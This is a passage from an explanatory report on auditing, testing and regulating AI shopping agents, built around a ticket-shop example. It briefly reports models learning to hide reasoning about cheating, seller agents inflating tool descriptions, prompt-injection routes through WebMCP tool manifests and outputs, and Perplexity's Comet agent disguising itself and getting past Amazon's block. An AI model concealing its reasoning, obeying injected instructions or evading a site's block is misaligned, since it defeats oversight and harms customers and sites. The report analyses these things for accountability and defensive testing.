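The employee could also recalculate record 3, which would make the chain consistent again but change its final hash from b905 to, for example, 70cf. The chain therefore protects the customer only if someone outside the shop has a copy of the original final hash. The simplest solution is to print b905 in the customer's confirmation email and send the same hash to the agent's provider, because the shop can't change either copy later.

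An intact chain can't show an event that the shop never logged. If the shop charged the card a second time without writing a record, the three hashes would still match. The chain also can't show that a record was true when the shop wrote it. An investigator can only catch these problems by comparing records from different parties. For example, the payment company would have two charges under a transaction number where the shop has one sale.

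### What agents keep today

In principle, agents could leave better records than human assistants do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to document their activity automatically and in detail. But it also says that visibility into agents is still limited, partly because they work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

Outsiders know little about what records deployed agents keep. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that frameworks for building agents already logged some actions, but that some companies also offered business customers access to their models without logging. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. Those terms may have changed since, and the AI Agent Index doesn't include retention periods among its main findings. If a provider deleted its logs after 72 hours, the customer who bought tickets on 5 December and found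 the wrong seats on 12 December would be four days too late to consult them.

A browser's history doesn't replace these logs. It records which pages the browser opened, but not whether the customer or the agent pressed a button, or what inputs a WebMCP tool received.

The law doesn't fill the gap yet. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs, which must be retained for at least six months, but doesn't specify fields for tool calls or delegation. The EU has also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Even then, an agent that buys theatre tickets probably won't count as high-risk under the Act.

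Some providers also save the agent's written reasoning, which could help explain why an agent chose F12 but doesn't prove it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites research in which models penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide it. The calls an agent made are better evidence of what it did than its own explanation.

### Retention and profiling

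A detailed audit trail can do harm even if nobody tampers with it, because it reveals a customer's tastes and budget. Chan and colleagues observe that if agents take over a wide range of activities, information about agents may be equivalent to information about their users. They warn that governments and the companies that run agents could use this information for surveillance.

The shop may also be tempted to stop offering a customer seats at £60 once it sees from the agent's token that the customer will pay up to £80. AP2 can reduce this problem when the customer is away, because the maximum price belongs in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies. The shop sees only the final order, unless it processes its own payments.

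If the shop does learn the limit, it should use that figure only to refuse orders above it. It should store the audit trail separately from its marketing data and bar the staff who set prices from reading it. The pseudonym helps only if the shop keeps the list of real names elsewhere. It should also be random rather than a hash of an email address, because anyone with a list of addresses could hash them all and find the match.

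The shop doesn't need to keep every record for the same length of time:

| Record | When to delete the details | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | After a day, keeping only totals | They reveal the most about a customer's interests and matter least in a dispute |
| Holds without a purchase | After 30 days | Staff need time to spot accounts that repeatedly block seats |
| Purchases, with the hold and the approval | Six months after the performance | The customer may not discover the mistake until they sit down |
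| Changes of email address | After a year | A thief may wait before using a stolen account |

For purchases, the retention period should start at the performance, not the sale. Theatres often sell tickets many months ahead, so a shop that deleted its records six months after the sale might have none left by the time of the performance. Pustozerova and colleagues raise a similar concern about the AI Act's six-month period, which may end before anyone notices a slow-building attack.

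Deleting a record would normally break the chain of hashes. The shop can avoid this by chaining each record's hash instead of the record itself, so that it can delete the record and keep the hash. Each record also needs a random value that the shop deletes with it. Otherwise, someone could reconstruct a simple order from its hash by trying every combination of seats and prices.

### Who may inspect the records

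Customers should be able to see and download their own records from their account page without giving a reason. The page should work with a screen reader and use ordinary language. Most people would find "Your agent held F12 and F13 at 6.32 pm" more useful than a block of JSON.

Everyone else needs a reason. Chan and colleagues recommend giving each party the least detailed access that serves its purpose, from totals to records without names to records that identify people. The shop could apply this as follows:

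| Who | What they can see | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Shop staff | The records of one order | An open complaint or a specific suspicion of abuse |
| Agent's provider | Its own agent's calls and the shop's answers | A fault or complaint involving that agent |
| Payment company | The approval, the price and the receipt | A disputed payment |
| Researchers | Totals, or samples without names | An approved research project |
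| Outside authority | Totals by default, and identified records for a particular investigation | A stated need, which someone independent has approved |

The shop should also log every inspection and show customers who has looked at their records. The same limits should apply to the provider's half of the trail, which is more sensitive because it may contain conversations about health, money or other people. The provider needs to release only two messages from the chat to settle the argument about the aisle.

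A harder case is an agent that searches without a login and causes trouble. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity of the person behind an agent and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers can identify subscribers in a criminal investigation. The shop could then pursue someone who blocked the whole hall without asking every visitor for their name. But the intermediary would be an attractive target for thieves, and even the threat of losing anonymity can discourage whistleblowers. The paper also leaves open who should be able to request a name and under what conditions.

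### Reporting incidents

A customer who gets the wrong seats has an ordinary complaint and should be able to take it to either the shop or the provider, through a published contact like the one for faults in the shop's tools. Whichever company receives the complaint should use the transaction number to get the relevant records from the other, because the customer can't tell which company made the mistake.

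If the same thing happens to many customers, the shop should report it to the provider immediately and tell the customers affected. It should also notify an outside authority if an agent has taken over accounts, charged people without approval or blocked a large part of the hall. Near misses are worth reporting to the provider too. If forty customers reject middle seats because they had asked for the aisle, nobody has lost any money, but the agent has a fault.

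Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into three groups, which lead investigators to different evidence:

| Kind of cause | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| System | The provider's standing instructions tell the agent to prefer the cheapest seats | The provider's documentation |
| Context | The shop's tool labels F12 as an aisle seat | The tool's descriptions and answers |
| The agent's own error | The agent overlooks the customer's second message | The agent's activity log |

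The categories can overlap. An agent may overlook a message because its standing instructions are too long, for example.

Pustozerova and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts, would also log what the agent reads from and writes to its memory. Suppose a page the agent visited in October contained a false claim in hidden text that this customer prefers middle seats, and the agent saved it. In December, relying on that claim, the agent buys seats F12 and F13. Its log for that day contains nothing suspicious, and an investigator will find the cause only if the provider recorded when the false preference entered the agent's memory.

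There isn't yet an obvious place to send a report about a shopping agent. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems. Public incident databases are voluntary and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning, as Ezell and colleagues note. The researchers recommend separating what goes into a report from what companies keep and hand over when an investigator asks.

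That separation also limits the damage if a report leaks. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted experts, who warned of data leaks and attacks on the reporting system. The shop's first report should therefore list the tool, the versions, the number of customers affected and the transaction numbers, but no names or conversations.

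## Testing for false conformance and manipulated descriptions

The ticket shop's audit trail keeps the description of each tool an agent used, whether or not that description is true, so someone also has to check that the tools do what the shop says they do. Accessibility testing shows why a good score isn't enough, since some companies will settle for one if it costs less than making the page usable.

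### A perfect score for an unusable page

Lighthouse, a testing tool built into Google's Chrome browser, scores a page's accessibility from 0 to 100. In 2019 the web developer Manuel Matuzović tried to make a page as bad as he could without losing a point, and described the result in *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*. He started with a short, accessible page and then shut out one group of visitors after another:

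- an ARIA attribute removed the whole page from the accessibility tree, so screen readers found nothing to read
- a script cancelled every key press
- the style sheet hid the mouse pointer and disabled clicks
- the text faded to 3 per cent opacity, which made it almost invisible

The page still scored 100, because Lighthouse looks for a list of known faults and Matuzović had chosen others.

By October 2021 Lighthouse's developers had closed two of these gaps. In a later talk with the same title, published by Conffab, Matuzović's page scored only 95 when he hid it from screen readers and 94 when he faded the text. He got around the first check by making the link and form fields unreachable by keyboard, and the second by fading the text with a different style property, which returned both scores to 100.

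Nobody would build this page for real customers. The note beside the score also states that software can detect only some accessibility problems. Matuzović was criticising people who publish the score and ignore the note.

### Accessibility overlays

An accessibility overlay is a plug-in that alters a page in the visitor's browser and leaves the site's code unchanged. The company accessiBe sold an overlay called accessWidget from $490 a year. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint*, accessiBe promised that one line of code would meet 30 per cent of WCAG's requirements immediately. It also promised that AI would handle the other 70 per cent within 48 hours and then rescan the site every day.

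In January 2025 the FTC alleged that these claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Manual tests of sites with accessWidget had found screen readers announcing a five-star rating as a "previous" button and pictures of steak as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". Some keyboard users couldn't get out of a search box. The FTC alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked, and that the company had paid for articles that looked like independent reviews.

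The FTC approved a final order in April 2025. Its main terms are:

- accessiBe pays $1 million.
- It may not claim that its automated products can make any site comply with WCAG, or keep it compliant, without reliable evidence.
- It must disclose its connections to reviewers.
- It must tell customers before they pay that the overlay won't fix pages on other companies' domains that don't use it.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with accessiBe defines reliable evidence as tests or other research that qualified people conduct objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The order lasts 20 years, according to Mondaq. Each violation can cost up to $51,744, the FTC said when it announced the settlement. accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but says it disagrees with them and settled to avoid a lengthy legal process.

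The complaint describes failures "in a number of instances", so it doesn't establish how often overlays help or harm. But the evidence requirement would suit agent interfaces well, since a company selling "agent-ready" booking software could make equally broad promises.

Many sites with overlays have still faced lawsuits. The monthly counts in UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* add up to 1,416 suits against companies that used an overlay, or 28 per cent of the year's total. In March 2026 the figure was 114 of 444, according to UsableNet's *ADA Accessibility Lawsuit Tracker*. UsableNet, which sells rival services, concludes that overlays don't reduce legal risk. The counts show that an overlay doesn't guarantee protection from lawsuits, but they can't prove UsableNet's conclusion because they don't include the share of similar sites that have an overlay and weren't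 sued.

Feingold describes one such case in *Another Web Access Overlay Company Sued by a Small Business* (2025). The online florist BloomsyBox subscribed to an overlay from UserWay in July 2023, and a blind person who couldn't use the site sued the florist that December. BloomsyBox is now suing UserWay over its advertising. In February 2026 a magistrate judge recommended that the main claims go ahead.

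### Image descriptions written for search engines

Some sites write image descriptions for search engines instead of blind customers. A useful description of the ticket shop's seating plan might be "Seating plan, with wheelchair spaces at the end of row A". A marketer who wants a higher search ranking might write "cheap theatre tickets London best seats West End deals". Sighted customers don't normally see either version, and an automated checker that tests only whether a description exists accepts both.

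Such a checker will even accept a file name as a description. A Twitter post by Vadim Makeev joking about this trick inspired Matuzović's experiment. The FTC found descriptions such as "img_4534 scaled" on sites that used accessWidget.

### False descriptions of tools

Tool descriptions have the same weakness, since most customers never see them and agents act on them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with the code behind them. They count a tool as inconsistent if its function differs from the described one, or if running it has an effect that the description leaves out. The ticket shop could go wrong in any of these ways:

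| Kind of mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| The tool does something else | A tool named "search_offers" places an order |
| The tool does less than described | A search of "all London theatres" covers only those that pay the shop |
| The tool does more than described | search_events also holds the first two seats it finds |
| The tool sends data elsewhere | search_events passes the customer's budget to an advertising network |
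| The description is too vague | "Processes seats" could mean showing, holding or buying them |

About one tool in ten (9.93 per cent) had a description that didn't match its code, most often because the description overstated what the tool could do. A small share of the servers accounted for most of the mismatches. The researchers used a language model to compare the descriptions with the code, so some of its judgements will be wrong. They reduced this risk by asking the model whether the description and code agreed, then whether they disagreed, and having it resolve any conflict between its answers.

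An inconsistency may be accidental. Descriptions fall out of date, and a developer may not think saving a customer's searches is worth mentioning. But sellers also have a reason to exaggerate when agents choose between them.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when AI agents write tool descriptions. They first ran ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram to learn which of 360 questions per platform each tool could answer. They then gave each tool a seller agent, whose only instruction was to get the tool selected more often. Buyer agents, running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to choose a tool from the descriptions alone.

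The sellers ran on five models, and with every one they claimed more and more for their tools, including data that the tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, buyers still mostly chose tools that worked. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied each other until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and began choosing by position in the list. On Amazon, buyers' success fell from 89 per cent to about 30 per cent, close to the 28 per cent that a random choice would have achieved. Real markets may suffer less, because the buyers in this experiment couldn't see reviews, usage counts or vendors' names.

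### Hidden instructions

A description can also contain instructions meant to take control of the agent. Google warns developers that such prompt injections can reach an agent through WebMCP in two ways. In a "malicious manifest", the website hides instructions in a tool's name, parameters or description. In a "contaminated output", a tool on an otherwise trustworthy site returns instructions written by someone else, for example in a user's comment.

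An honest ticket shop mainly has to worry about contaminated outputs, such as promoters' event descriptions. Google recommends that agent developers mark such text as data and reject answers above a set length. If developers also use a separate model to check each planned call, that model should preferably not receive the untrusted text. It might flag a new email address as unnecessary for a request for two tickets.

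Chrome for Developers advises sites to keep each tool's description within 500 characters. A short description leaves less room for hidden instructions, but sellers can still be dishonest in one, as they were in *Toolflation* with only 300 characters each.

### How much wording and design sway shopping agents

Sellers can influence agents without lying to them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* describes tests in a simulated shop where an AI model rewrote one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on which model was buying. The change wasn't statistically significant in three-quarters of the tests, but in one it was almost 24 points.

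The shop's own choices had larger effects. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10 per cent to between 20 and 43 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as one in the bottom right corner. Telling agents to ignore position didn't help much. These were 2025 models, and an update to one of them switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so test results for one version may not hold for the next.

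Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured influence in money. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sales message to one and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the message's "price-equivalent". These are results for GPT-4o, an older model, choosing headphones:

| Message | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
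|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |

The best-seller claim could offset about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones, whereas the stock warning could offset only about $2. A tester who only counted choices at equal prices would miss this difference, because the two messages look almost equally powerful there. The best-seller claim was worth only 1.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet, so the results for one model don't transfer to others. The exact percentages are uncertain because each product category had only six pairs of products.

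Preferring a best-seller can be rational, since other customers' choices can be evidence of quality, but manipulative page design is harder to defend. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave agents 700 web tasks containing designs that could lead to unexpected spending, unwanted notifications or a loss of privacy. The designs succeeded against agents in more than 70 per cent of tasks, and against people in an average of 31 per cent. A page that seems acceptable in tests with human customers might therefore mislead most agents.

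### A test procedure for the ticket shop

A tester could check the shop in five steps:

1. Compare what the shop tells people and agents. For one performance, the tester saves the page, its accessibility tree, the list of tools and the tools' answers, and then compares prices, fees, seats, times and refund terms. The list of tools should come from the live page, because advertising and analytics scripts share the site's origin, as *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) points out, and may add tools of their own.
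2. Call each tool and check its declared effects. Using a test account, the tester records the seat map, the account details, any charges and any data the page sends elsewhere, before and after each call. A search that changes the seat map fails, however well the shop has described it.
3. Repeat the checks from an unannounced client. Scrapers already pose as ordinary browsers, and a tester can do the same from a home internet connection. Otherwise, the shop could recognise the tester and show it correct prices that other visitors don't get.
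4. Give disabled customers and agents the same tasks. One task might be to buy two aisle seats for Saturday evening for under £80. The participants should include people who use screen readers, keyboards and speech recognition, and agents from several providers. Anyone who ends up with middle seats has failed the task, even if the purchase went through.
5. Retest after each change to the page, a tool's description or the code behind it. *MCP-38* (2026) notes that MCP gives agents no built-in way to verify that a tool is still the one they approved. The shop can publish a hash of each tested description, so that agents notice a new one. The hash doesn't cover the code, so the tester should also repeat some calls at random times.

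*SusBench* (2025), a useful model for the fourth step, inserted nine types of manipulative design into live websites and compared how five agents and 29 people dealt with them. The ticket shop's tester could also add a harmless instruction to a test event's description and see whether any agent follows it.

Unannounced testing conflicts with the rule that agents should identify themselves before they hold seats or spend money. The shop can make an exception by agreeing to the tests in advance without knowing their dates. In return, the testers should hold only a few seats at a time, buy refundable tickets and tell the shop afterwards what they did.

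### When the page and the tool give different prices

Suppose the tester compares the price of seats F12 and F13 in three places:

| | Shop's page | search_events | Theatre's own box office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tickets | £70 | £70 | £70 |
| Booking fee | £6 | Not mentioned | None |
| Total | £76 | £70 | £70 |

A customer who reads the pages can see that the shop charges £6 more than the box office. An agent that relies on the tool finds the same price at both, and may pick the shop because it comes first in a list. The approval prompt then shows the correct total of £76. The customer approves it because it's below the £80 limit, without knowing that the box office is cheaper.

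None of the earlier safeguards catches this fault. The false price affected the agent's choice of seller, but the customer later approved the exact price that the server charged, and the records match.

To find the cause, the tester repeats the comparison for 20 performances. If the gap always equals the booking fee, changes in ticket prices can't explain it. The shop's developers find that search_events reads the ticket price from the database, while the page adds the fee later. They make the page and the tool take the total from the same calculation, and the tester runs all 20 comparisons again.

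The tester also runs them from a client that doesn't identify the tester. If the tool includes the fee only when it can identify the tester, a coding mistake is no longer the most likely reason for the omission.

### Who should test and what they should publish

The shop should test every new version, because it can stop a faulty one before customers use it. Booking platforms should test the tools they supply to thousands of shops. Since both have an interest in passing, an independent tester should also check a sample of sites. The outside authority should choose the sample and the tester. Shops could share the cost by paying a fee to the authority, so that no tester relies on a particular shop for income.

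On each site, the tester should choose performances at random. If 5 per cent of a shop's performances have the wrong price, a sample of 59 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is about 0.05. If only 1 per cent have the wrong price, the tester needs a sample of 299 for the same chance. These sample sizes apply when the shop has many more performances on sale than the tester checks.

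A random sample may contain very few wheelchair spaces or discounted tickets, so the tester should check some of these separately. Complaints are also a good guide to where faults are. The tester should publish the results of these extra checks apart from those of the random sample, since combining them would make faults look more common than they are.

The published results should include:

- the criteria, the date and the versions of the tools and agents
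- the number of checks and how the tester chose them
- each failure, with the page's information beside the tool's
- the date on which the shop repaired it, and the result of the retest

Other people should be able to repeat the tests. Buecheler and colleagues released their prompts, code and logs, but not a ready-made library of manipulative descriptions. The tester should likewise withhold the details of a working prompt injection until the shop has fixed the problem.

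### Scores for "agent readiness"

Some companies already score websites on how ready they are for agents. Cloudflare's scans for its Agent Readiness score look for robots.txt and Content Signals, among other things. Lumar's readiness scanner checks every page for the preferences that the IETF's AIPREF group is defining, but doesn't count them yet. Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* explains that the specifications are still drafts and that in October 2026 only their authors' own demonstrations used them.

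Lumar's caution is sensible, since a site shouldn't lose points for ignoring an unfinished standard. But its explanation shows that a scanner could check little even once the standard is final. Under the current drafts, the scanner could detect an entry that software can't parse, such as one with capital letters in a key. It couldn't determine whether the entry reflects what the site's owner wants or whether AI companies respect it.

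A site passes checks of this kind by publishing the right files in the right format. This helps agents find tools, but the ticket shop could pass every check even if its search_events tool left out the booking fee. A more informative label would list each tool, the tests it passed and the date of each test.

### Whether companies will game the tests

One objection is that companies will game any test they can read. Matuzović needed only a few lines of code to get round each new rule in Lighthouse, and a shop that profits from a hidden fee would have a stronger motive than he did.

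How easy a test is to game depends on what it measures. Lighthouse checks a page's code as a proxy for whether people can use the page, so a developer can pass the test and still make the page unusable. A tester who buys a ticket can compare the charge with the advertised price directly. If the shop can't tell testers from customers, the only reliable way to pass is to advertise the right price to everyone.

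The shop could still move the manipulation somewhere the tester doesn't look, such as the order of search results. Testers should therefore keep the dates, accounts and selected performances secret, and change some of the tasks each time. They should still publish the criteria so that honest developers, who don't need the other details, can meet them.

Published criteria also make it easier to prove that a claim is false. "Agent-ready" is too vague to disprove, but a customer can disprove "search_events returns the full price, including fees" by showing one result that omits a fee. The FTC was able to challenge accessiBe partly because the company had promised WCAG compliance within 48 hours, and testers could compare that promise with what a screen reader read aloud.

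## Enforcing the rules through courts, regulators and network operators

A tester may find that a shop's tool hides a fee, or an audit trail may show that an agent blocked half the seats in a theatre. These findings change nothing unless someone can make the site or the agent's provider stop. Amazon's case against Perplexity over the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser is the most prominent attempt to do that in court.

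### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began before the Comet browser. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, gives Amazon's account. According to the letter, in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts it managed, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's agent shopping in customers' own accounts while the browser identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and when Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version of Comet that got past the block.

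Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon has to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond its authorisation, and obtained information by doing so. It also has to prove a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that she thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, whatever Amazon's customers had allowed. The order was due to take effect on 17 March, but the appeals court paused it (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction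 blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) says the injunction had kept Comet out of Amazon accounts, but this appears to be a mistake, because the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that the pauses prevented the order from ever taking effect.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction on 4 August. A three-judge panel held that Amazon was unlikely to win under either statute because the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The panel sent the case back to the district court, and on 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place despite a further request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

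### Why the route of the data mattered

The judges' conclusion depended on which computer talked to which. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the route, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A customer asks Comet's agent to find a product on Amazon.
2. Comet, running on the customer's computer, requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
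3. The agent takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to press.
5. The agent presses the button in Comet, and the customer's computer sends the next request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore never communicate directly with Amazon's. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers still direct every step. But the judges read "access" as entering a computer system, and they didn't think Perplexity's servers entered Amazon's by receiving screenshots and returning instructions. The agent itself couldn't have broken the law either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person. They wrote that the agent, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

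Earlier cases didn't settle the matter. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable after its own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a district court declined to extend liability to a browser extension that passively collected data already sent to the user's computer. Comet's agent does more than that extension, but Ropes & Gray, another law firm, explains that the judges considered it decisive that the company's servers did not connect to the website.

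The judges also had a reason to read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) narrowly. It is a criminal law as well as a basis for private lawsuits, so courts resolve its ambiguities in favour of the accused. If Perplexity committed a crime by accessing Amazon's site, customers who asked it to shop for them might have committed one too.

The ruling may not protect an agent that works through a browser on its provider's servers, because those servers would contact the website directly. The judges did not decide whether direct contact, or closer control by the provider, would change the result. Providers therefore have a legal reason to run agents in the customer's own browser, where websites have the most trouble recognising them.

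The data's route is also a poor guide to harm. If an agent holds seats all day at the ticket shop, other customers can't buy them, no matter where the agent's browser runs. Distinguishing between routes makes sense in a law about breaking into computers, but a rule about holding seats would need a different test.

### The best case for each side

Amazon's strongest argument is that shopping agents should identify themselves openly. Its spokesperson compared them to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants that have agreed to take part. A shop that can't recognise an agent can't limit it, investigate it or warn its provider about a fault. Kaba also argued that disguising Comet interfered with Amazon's security when researchers had already shown that attackers could manipulate the browser. Amazon then had to pay people to trace the agent, block it, and start again when Perplexity got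 around the block.

Perplexity's strongest argument is that customers may choose the software they shop with. They were allowed to use their own accounts and had asked for the help. In a blog post that Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes, Perplexity said Comet keeps login details only on the customer's device and accused Amazon of caring more about showing people advertisements. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, argues that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully developers of helpful tools.

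The judges found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak and abstract. One complaint was that the agent might not choose the best price or product, which customers can decide for themselves. Amazon's security concerns did not persuade the judges either. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The two companies' arguments are more compatible than their dispute suggests. Customers can have a right to use an agent even if it isn't allowed to call itself Chrome, and a shop can need to recognise agents without being entitled to ban them all. Perplexity could have identified its agent and still argued that Amazon had to let it in, though it probably expected Amazon to block an identified agent immediately.

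### The claims that remain

The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction under two anti-hacking laws. As ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out, the judges didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. They also left open claims in contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs) and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

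On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that leans on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation is so far unproven. If the court was wrong about how Comet works, its ruling would be much weaker, because it rests on those technical facts.

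The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised recommendations, so its security and commercial reasons are again hard to separate.

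A website can win a contract claim even when a hacking claim fails. The scraping company hiQ won a ruling against LinkedIn under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 2022, but the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with hiQ under a permanent injunction and liable for $500,000 in damages.

The ticket shop's contract is with the customer, not the agent's provider. The shop could require agents to identify themselves and close the account of a customer whose agent doesn't, but that punishes someone who may not know what the agent sends. To hold the provider liable, the shop would have to show that the provider had itself accepted the terms, or rely on a claim such as interference with the shop's contracts.

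In a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG* from 2007. As he understands the murky facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for grabbing scarce tickets and relayed their requests through many IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman wonders whether the Ninth Circuit's ruling means Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers, or whether the 2007 ruling means Amazon should win on other grounds. The second reading seems more useful for Amazon, since a provider that helps its customers evade limits does more than supply a tool.

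Goldman also sees danger in making such terms easy to enforce. People could face legal trouble for ordinary browsing if they had to check every site's conditions first, and site owners will claim more power than they need.

### What courts have made of robots.txt

Courts have been reluctant to treat robots.txt as a technical barrier to access. Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPTBot had scraped its sites despite a ban in the file. One of its claims relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work.

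Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim. He wrote that a line in robots.txt controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn (quoted in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog). According to Courthouse News, he also reasoned that a crawler doesn't circumvent anything by disregarding an instruction.

Ziff Davis tried again with more detailed allegations about OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt, industry practice and changes to how GPTBot handled the file. In *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Stein (2025) refused in December 2025 to let it add them. The refusal makes sense under the statute, because a company's knowledge of robots.txt doesn't make the file a barrier to access. It is also consistent with RFC 9309, which states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation.

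The rulings reject one claim, and other parts of Ziff Davis's case survived, so they don't make it lawful to copy whatever a crawler can reach. Robots.txt can also matter as evidence. In *Field v. Google* (2006), an author had not used a simple tag that would have kept his pages out of Google's cache, and the court treated the omission as implied permission. In *AP v. Meltwater* (2013), another court refused to infer permission to copy news articles just because robots.txt didn't ban it.

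A different theory worked in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), where the facts are closer to what agents do. Bidder's Edge compared auctions across sites and sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. The court ordered it to stop for trespass to chattels, a doctrine that protects physical property such as servers from interference. The court was concerned about the load if many other companies did the same. The ticket shop could make a similar argument about agents that overload its servers, but probably not about an agent that locks every seat in the hall with a few requests that put little load on them.

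Unlike robots.txt, a login would actually control access. However, the DMCA protects only copyrighted works, so it might cover the shop's reviews but not its seats.

### The crawler commitment in the EU's code of practice

In the European Union, a voluntary code has given robots.txt some legal weight. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including publishers' right to opt out of text and data mining. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and providers can sign it to help show compliance.

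Signatories to the copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 specifies it. They also commit to respect other suitable machine-readable ways of reserving rights, not to circumvent effective technological measures, and to give rightsholders a contact point for complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

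This gives a published promise more force than it had when Liu and colleagues tested crawlers. A signatory whose crawler ignores robots.txt can no longer rely on the code as evidence that it complies with the Act. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act, but it can show compliance in another way.

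The commitment covers crawling for text and data mining and for training models. It doesn't clearly apply to user-triggered fetchers, and it doesn't apply at all to agents that hold seats.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track was a browser setting that added the line "DNT: 1" to each web request, asking sites not to track the visitor. Major browsers began to offer it in 2011, but companies never agreed on what they had to do when they received it, and most ignored it. California required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by disclosing that it did nothing. W3C closed its working group on the signal in 2019, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

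Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is technically almost the same. The browser sends "Sec-GPC: 1". But Californian rules require the businesses they cover to treat the signal as a valid request to stop selling or sharing the visitor's personal information.

California has penalised companies over failures to honour browser signals that opt users out of the sale of their data. The cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million in 2022 after the state's attorney general alleged, among other things, that it had failed to process these signals. In 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Tractor Supply, a farm supply retailer, $1.35 million for several violations, including ignoring opt-out signals.

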